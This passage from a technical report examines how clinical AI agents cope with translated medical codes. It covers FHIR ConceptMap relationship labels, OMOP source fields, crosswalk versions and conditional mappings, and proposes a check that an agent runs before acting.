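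That study also suggests that finding codes was not the agents' main difficulty. In eight of the tasks, giving the agents clinical rules without any item codes raised average agreement with the reference answers by 0.162 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full guide, which included the codes, added only another 0.024, which could be due to chance. Agreement was usually partial, and even with the full guide, only 25 of 280 runs using OpenAI's models passed every check.

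In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied changes to the tools used by agents outside medicine. They renamed fields, added outdated examples to the instructions and offered additional, similar-looking tools. These changes caused a small model to fail 67 tasks it had previously completed. In 65 of them, simple software could detect that the model's request was invalid or incomplete. Sending the model an explanation of the error and letting it try again fixed 52 of the 67.

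A search for a replaced drug code would probably pass such a check. The old code has the right format and is in the right field, so there is no error to send back to the agent. The method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues works for changes that make a request invalid, but the hospital alerts and prediction models failed on requests and records that were still valid.

There is also little evidence from hospitals that use agents. Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical AI agents and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. None of the studies described here documents a real incident in which an agent acted on a mistranslated code. They were not designed to find one, so this does not show that such incidents are rare.

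### A replaced drug code

We can therefore only infer how an agent would cope with a change of codes. Suppose the pharmacy replaces its code for lithium, L10, with L72. It closes every patient's L10 prescription and opens a new one under L72, but nobody tells the clinic's agent.

A fixed rule that looks for active prescriptions under L10 would find nobody. It would fail for the same reason as the amiodarone alert, but all at once. The agent could recover from an empty search for L10 by downloading all of the patient's prescriptions and reading the label "lithium carbonate" next to L72. It could also check a second source, such as a doctor's note or a recent blood lithium test. This is plausible because Knorr and colleagues' trained agent already found test results by their labels.

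The agent could also do worse than the rule. It might see the closed prescription, find no active one under L10 and reasonably conclude that the patient had stopped taking lithium. In the tests by Cuturrufo and colleagues, agents often drew a firm conclusion when the record did not justify one. The fixed rule cannot make this mistake because it only checks for a code and does not infer why it is missing.

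Suppose 200 patients at the clinic take lithium, and the agent recognizes the new code for 190 of them. The agent would help those 190, whom the rule would have missed, but its failure for the other ten would be harder to notice. The rule's reminders would stop suddenly, which someone looking at a chart might see, while the agent's would fall by only 5%. The methods for monitoring hospital alerts had trouble detecting even a drop of about 17%.

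The agent might also miss different patients each week, since agents do not always behave the same way twice. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed an estimated 57% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 28% in all three. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports a similar gap for agents that had to match users' words to the values stored in a medical database. The share of tasks they completed in all five attempts was up to about 60 percentage points lower than the share they completed at least once.

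### Errors written back into the record

When a rule-based reminder fails to appear, the patient's record doesn't change. Staff at Brigham repaired the amiodarone alert by adding a code, and the rule could then use records that were still correct. An agent that can write to the record may leave an error in it. Suppose the lithium agent wrongly adds "lithium stopped in June" to the patient's medication summary, and the clinic's other software relies on that summary. If a doctor later prescribes ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to a dangerous level, the software gives no warning because the summary lists lithium as stopped.

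Teaching the agent about L72 would prevent new mistakes but would not remove the false statement. Staff would have to find everything the agent wrote after the code changed and check each entry against a source that does not depend on the first mistake. The agent might read the summary the following week and treat it as confirmation.

False entries could also accumulate. If the agent has a probability p of writing one each time it checks a patient, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false entry after n checks is:

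1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each patient had an independent 5% chance of a false entry each week, about 40% would have at least one after ten weeks, or 80 of the 200. The weekly checks would probably not be independent, because some records are more confusing than others. If the agent always failed on the same ten patients, the number would stay at ten. To predict how many patients would be affected, a hospital would need to know how its agent's mistakes were distributed across patients as well as how often they occurred.

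PhysicianBench cannot measure this kind of harm because no agent ever has to work with a record that an earlier agent got wrong. The benchmark checks the orders an agent has written, then deletes the whole test environment before the next task. This makes the comparison between models fair because one attempt cannot affect another. In the adrenal case, for example, if someone used the agent's plan to update the woman's diagnosis, the record would change from an unspecified code to a more specific but less accurate one for primary adrenal insufficiency.

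### Distinctions lost before the agent starts

Better reasoning cannot recover a distinction from a translated record that no longer contains any evidence of it. In the hypothetical hospital, 900 of the 1,000 patients under the shared code for diabetic coma have type 1 diabetes. If an agent sees only that code and answers "type 1" with probability q, its expected accuracy is:

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

The highest possible accuracy is 90%, when q is 1 and the agent always answers "type 1". A more capable model cannot exceed that, because it receives the same input for both groups. If it guessed "type 1" for 90% of patients to match the true proportions, its accuracy would fall to 82%.

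Most records contain more than one code, so an agent could use a patient's age, drugs and test results to guess better than the fixed rule. The limit then applies only to patients whose whole translated records are identical. For those patients, the agent needs information from outside the translated record to do better, such as the source code or the doctor's original note. Even the note is not always enough, since the agent in the adrenal case read the right diagnosis and still wrote the wrong one.

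Suppose the agent in the hypothetical hospital always answers "type 1" and writes that answer into each record as a new diagnosis. The rule that books patients into the insulin pump course would again have a specific code to look for, so it would seem to be fixed. It would book all 1,000 patients, including the 100 with type 2 diabetes, whose records would now contain a type 1 diagnosis that appears to justify the booking.

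## Translation records that an agent can check, 2023–2026

Software that translates a code has the original code, the crosswalk and often the versions of both lists. If it passes these along, an agent can check whether the translation lost anything that matters for the task. FHIR and OMOP both have fields for this information, though many are optional.

### Relationship labels

FHIR's format for a crosswalk is the ConceptMap. In Release 5 (March 2023), every pair of codes in a ConceptMap must have one of five labels. The table gives each label's meaning, taken from HL7 (2023), and an example.

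| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| equivalent | Both codes mean the same thing | ICD-9 code 576.2 and ICD-10 code K83.1, for obstruction of the bile duct |
| source-is-narrower-than-target | The target is broader | Coma in type 1 diabetes becomes "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus" |
| source-is-broader-than-target | The target is narrower | Injury to the renal artery becomes laceration of the right renal artery |
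| related-to | The codes are related, but the exact relationship is unknown | Eclampsia in a woman who delivered becomes eclampsia in the second trimester |
| not-related-to | The codes are unrelated | Fertility testing becomes a service for artificial eyes |

The two eclampsia codes overlap, but each covers some women the other does not. No label means "overlapping", so the map's author would have to choose "related-to" and could describe the overlap in a separate field. An agent that read only the label could not tell a known overlap from a pair nobody had examined closely.

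Release 5 also requires a comment if the target is narrower than the source or unrelated to it, unless the map is a draft. It does not require one if the target is broader, so a map can record that a translation loses detail without specifying which detail. An agent could identify the lost detail for the coma codes by comparing their descriptions, but probably not for a local code with a cryptic name.

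Older maps, written for Release 4, label a broader target "wider", which describes the target, while the Release 5 label, "source-is-narrower-than-target", describes the source. A programmer who confused the two could treat lost detail as added detail. HL7's *ConceptMap*, a table for converting the old labels, replaces both "wider" and "subsumes" with the same Release 5 label, so the distinction between them is lost.

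Many US hospitals may never use the Release 5 labels. According to *FHIR Versions*, a guide from the American research organization MITRE, the main US rules for using FHIR still rely on Release 4 and will skip to Release 6. In August 2026, Release 5 was still the current version, and according to HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*, another vote on Release 6 was certain. The working draft from that October keeps the same five labels, but HL7 has changed the rule on comments from a requirement to a recommendation.

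OMOP also labels how closely codes match, but not in its main link between them, "Maps to", which it uses for both equivalent and broader codes. Blau's *Concept relationship metadata and the community contribution spreadsheet* describes a separate file in the February 2025 vocabulary release that labels matches as exact, broad or narrow. The form for proposing new mappings also has a column for the reason behind each match, but the release did not include that column.

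### Codes with no match

A ConceptMap can record that a source code has no suitable target. This is more informative than a missing entry, which may only mean that the mapper had not reached that code. For missing entries, the map's author can specify whether to keep the source code, replace it with a fixed code, or consult another map.

Using a fixed code for anything missing from a map can hide the gap. Suppose the clinic's map has no entry for L72, the pharmacy's new lithium code, and its fixed code is "other medication". Lithium and every other drug missing from the map then become "other medication". That code is valid, so no error appears, and an agent searching for lithium finds nothing. If the map kept L72, the agent could at least look it up.

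A short list of unmatched codes can affect many patients. *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program* reports that 249 codes were missing from OMOP's dictionary. Only eight of them appeared in the hospital network's records, but one of the eight, for benzocaine with menthol, appeared in the records of about 50,000 patients.

OMOP gives unmapped records the code 0. A participant in *Concept ID = 0*, a discussion on OHDSI's forum, explains that a hospital can still use these records in its own queries and map them later, but OHDSI's network studies cannot use them.

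### What the translate operation returns

Software can request a translation from a server through FHIR's "translate" operation. For the type 1 coma code, the reply might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Result | True |
| Relationship | source-is-narrower-than-target |
| Concept | Coma associated with diabetes mellitus |
| Origin map | The address of the crosswalk that supplied the match |

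The result is "true" if at least one match has a relationship label other than "not-related-to", so a translation can return "true" and still lose some of the meaning. A program that checks only the result and saves the code would discard the label that warns of this. The server may also omit the label, because HL7 requires it in the map but not in the reply.

A translation request can name a target code set without specifying a purpose. HL7 warns that this "may lead to unsafe results". For example, a server might use a map written for national statistics to translate a diagnosis that an agent will use to choose a treatment. HL7 allows servers to refuse such requests.

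The map stores the label with a pair of codes, not in the patient's record. If the hospital saves only the target code, an agent cannot reliably look up the label later, because several source codes may map to that target with different labels. The conversion software therefore has to save the label or the source code when it translates the record.

### Keeping the source code

FHIR lets a diagnosis hold several codes, so a hospital can store the original code beside its translation. OMOP has one field for the exact text of the original entry and another that identifies the source code in OMOP's own dictionary. Vanderbilt's copy of the OMOP documentation gives the ICD-9 code 787.02 as an example of the exact-text field and states that standard analyses should not use that field. This makes sense for a study of many hospitals with different local codes, but an agent deciding what to do for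 one patient has a good reason to look at the original entry.

The code in the source field may itself be a translation. In *Populating source_value fields*, another forum discussion, a user describes data in which a private code for each diagnosis becomes an ICD-10 code and then an OMOP code. The private code leads back to the original record but means nothing to most users. The ICD-10 code is easy to search for, but it does not lead back to the original record and may already have lost detail. The database could keep the private code in the text field and the ICD-10 code in the other source field.

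Keeping source codes also depends on how thoroughly a hospital fills in the fields. By default, OHDSI's quality check allows up to 10% of records to lack an identified source code, for diagnoses, drugs and several other kinds of record. A database with ten million diagnoses could therefore pass with up to a million of them missing one. If most of those came from one clinic, an agent working there would rarely find the original code.

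### Naming the versions

A code can mean different things in different versions of a list, as LOINC code 18682-5 does. To interpret a translated record, an agent needs to know which versions of the source list, the target list and the crosswalk were used. If it applies a rule, it also needs to know the version of the rule's value set.

The two lists in a crosswalk can change on different schedules. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10 Map Specification* describes a map that uses the latest monthly release of SNOMED CT but the 2016 version of ICD-10. The map's date alone would not show which version of each list it uses.

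An agent also should not assume that a map with a higher version number is newer. HL7 lets each map's author choose any text as the version, and versions need not follow an order. It is safer to check whether the map's version is the one the rule's author used.

The All of Us software looks up codes in OMOP's crosswalk each time it converts the data, so it picks up corrections automatically. As a result, the same diagnosis can have a different standard code in the next quarterly update. Without knowing the crosswalk's version, a reader cannot tell whether the doctor changed the diagnosis or OHDSI changed the mapping. A difference report can show which codes changed, but only if the reader knows which two versions to compare.

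### Mappings with conditions

Some translations are correct only for certain patients. The National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025) specifies a map from SNOMED CT to the US version of ICD-10 that handles this with rules. The software tries the rules in order and uses the first one that fits the patient. The SNOMED CT code "Failure to gain weight", for example, has three possible targets:

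| Age when the problem began | ICD-10 code |
|---|---|
| Under 29 days | P92.6 |
| 29 days to 17 years | R62.51 |
| 18 years or older | R62.7 |

If the software lacks information needed to choose a code, the map can show that something is missing. Unexplained infertility has one target code for women and another for men. If the record does not give the patient's sex, the map returns no code, only a message that the diagnosis cannot be classified with the available data. A fracture of the shaft of the ulna, a bone in the forearm, becomes "S52.209?". The question mark stands for a character that shows, among other things, whether this is the patient's first visit for the fracture. Billing software would probably reject the incomplete code, so someone would have to supply the missing fact.

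Other gaps are harder to see because the translation adds facts that nobody recorded. Official US guidance translates diabetes of unspecified type as type 2, and the map translates salicylate poisoning of unspecified intent as accidental. These defaults let a hospital submit a claim, but an agent choosing patients for a type 2 diabetes program would need the original diagnosis code to notice that the type was unspecified.

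The conditions need exact definitions. The US map ends infancy at the first birthday and childhood at the 18th, while SNOMED International's map ends them at the second and the 19th. An agent given only the word "childhood" could treat an 18-year-old as an adult under the US map and a child under SNOMED International's, so a mapping should give the age limits as numbers.

The National Library of Medicine considers it "usually not appropriate" to label a SNOMED CT code and an ICD-10 code as equivalent, because the two code sets have different purposes and levels of detail. Its map provides conditions and written advice instead, so an agent that required an "equivalent" label would have to check every translation made with the map. SNOMED International's *Concept Map in R5* proposes a way to represent these conditions and advice in FHIR, but it does not specify how software should send the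 patient's age or sex with a request.

### A check before the agent acts

Suppose an agent takes over bookings for the insulin pump course at the hypothetical hospital. It receives the shared code for diabetic coma with the label "source-is-narrower-than-target", which means that the shared code is broader than the original. The shared code is enough to arrange follow-up visits after any diabetic coma, but for the pump course the agent has to recover the type of diabetes.

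It looks up the source code and finds the one for coma in type 2 diabetes, so it does not book the patient. If the source code were missing, the agent would ask a nurse to confirm the type of diabetes before booking anything. In general, the agent would follow these steps:

1. List the facts that the decision depends on, such as "type 1 diabetes".
2. Find the label, the source code, any conditions on the mapping, and the versions of the code sets, crosswalk and value set.
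3. Use the translated code if the versions and conditions fit and the label is "equivalent". Also use it if the target is broader but every source code under it would lead to the same decision.
4. Otherwise, look up the source code in the correct version of its own list, and act if that settles the question.
5. If it does not, refer the case to a person, along with both codes and the missing fact.
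6. Save the source code, the versions and the reason for the decision. Never record a guess as a diagnosis.

In the second part of step 3, the agent applies the exact test for a translated rule to a single target code. It needs the whole crosswalk to do this, because the label on one pair does not show which other source codes map to the same target.

If the correct source codes were still available for 950 of the hospital's 1,000 patients assigned the shared code, an agent that followed the steps could decide the cases of those 950 patients itself and refer the other 50.

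### Costs and limits

Referrals take staff time. If N is the number of translated records, d is the share for which the decision depends on lost detail, and m is the share of those without a usable source code, then:

Referrals = N × d × m

In the pump course example, this is 1,000 × 1 × 0.05, or 50 referrals. At ten minutes each, they would take about eight hours. If no source codes survived, all 1,000 cases would need review, which would take about 167 hours. Staff would then be doing most of the work the hospital wanted the agent to do. With that many similar cases, they might also stop reading carefully. Referral helps only if staff read the cases, and Equifax's staff did not review most of the documents that consumers submitted online.

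A hospital can reduce repeated referrals by having someone correct the crosswalk. Under HL7's guide to converting FHIR records to OMOP, developers should report a mapping that is itself faulty to OHDSI's vocabulary group instead of working around it locally. Everyone who uses the crosswalk then gets the correction, though the agent may have to keep referring cases until it arrives.

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent has no reason to check a translation marked "equivalent". If a crosswalk labeled GPT-4o's mistaken match between acquired and congenital laryngomalacia "equivalent", step 3 would not catch the error.

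Even correct labels would not have prevented the amiodarone failure or the incomplete search for knee arthritis, because the codes' meanings matched in both cases. A hospital would still need to monitor its alerts and check its value sets.

Sometimes the agent cannot get the source code. The hospitals in the shared-vector project did not exchange individual patients' records, so an outside agent would have had no source code to look up. A hospital may also refuse to release source codes because a rare diagnosis can help identify a patient. The hospital could instead answer a narrow question, such as whether the source code specifies type 1 diabetes, but someone would have to build and maintain that service.

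### Evidence and requirements

The case for this procedure rests on reasoning about its design. HL7's specifications describe how to store and exchange the information but do not report tests of whether it improves decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same agent the same cases with and without the translation records, then comparing the number of wrong actions and referrals.

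*SNOMED CT Template–Based Interoperability for Multi-Standard Outputs*, by Helleputte, Borshchivska and colleagues, describes a related system. A language model extracts facts from medical notes, and software assigns SNOMED CT codes with confidence scores before converting the results to OMOP and FHIR. The researchers report that translations were more faithful and needed less manual correction in preliminary evaluations. They give no figures and did not test whether the confidence scores led to better decisions.

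The evidence that agents can use definitions of codes is stronger, since explanations of status codes greatly improved two models' results in tests by Cuturrufo and colleagues. But the researchers supplied correct definitions written for the task, while a hospital's labels may be missing or wrong. The best evidence that retained source codes are useful comes from audits that depended on them, such as the one by Hripcsak and colleagues, rather than from tests of agents.

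HL7 sets the clearest requirement for labels, which is that every pair in a Release 5 ConceptMap must have one. The rule applies to people who write maps in that format, not to a hospital that stores only the translated codes, and HL7 still classes the format as "trial use". For versions, CMS specifies which code-set releases its official quality measures use each year.

US certification rules for health record software are also changing. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule scheduled for publication on October 28, covers decision support among other topics. According to its summary, the rule removes and revises requirements to reduce the burden on developers and providers. The summary does not mention labels for translated codes.
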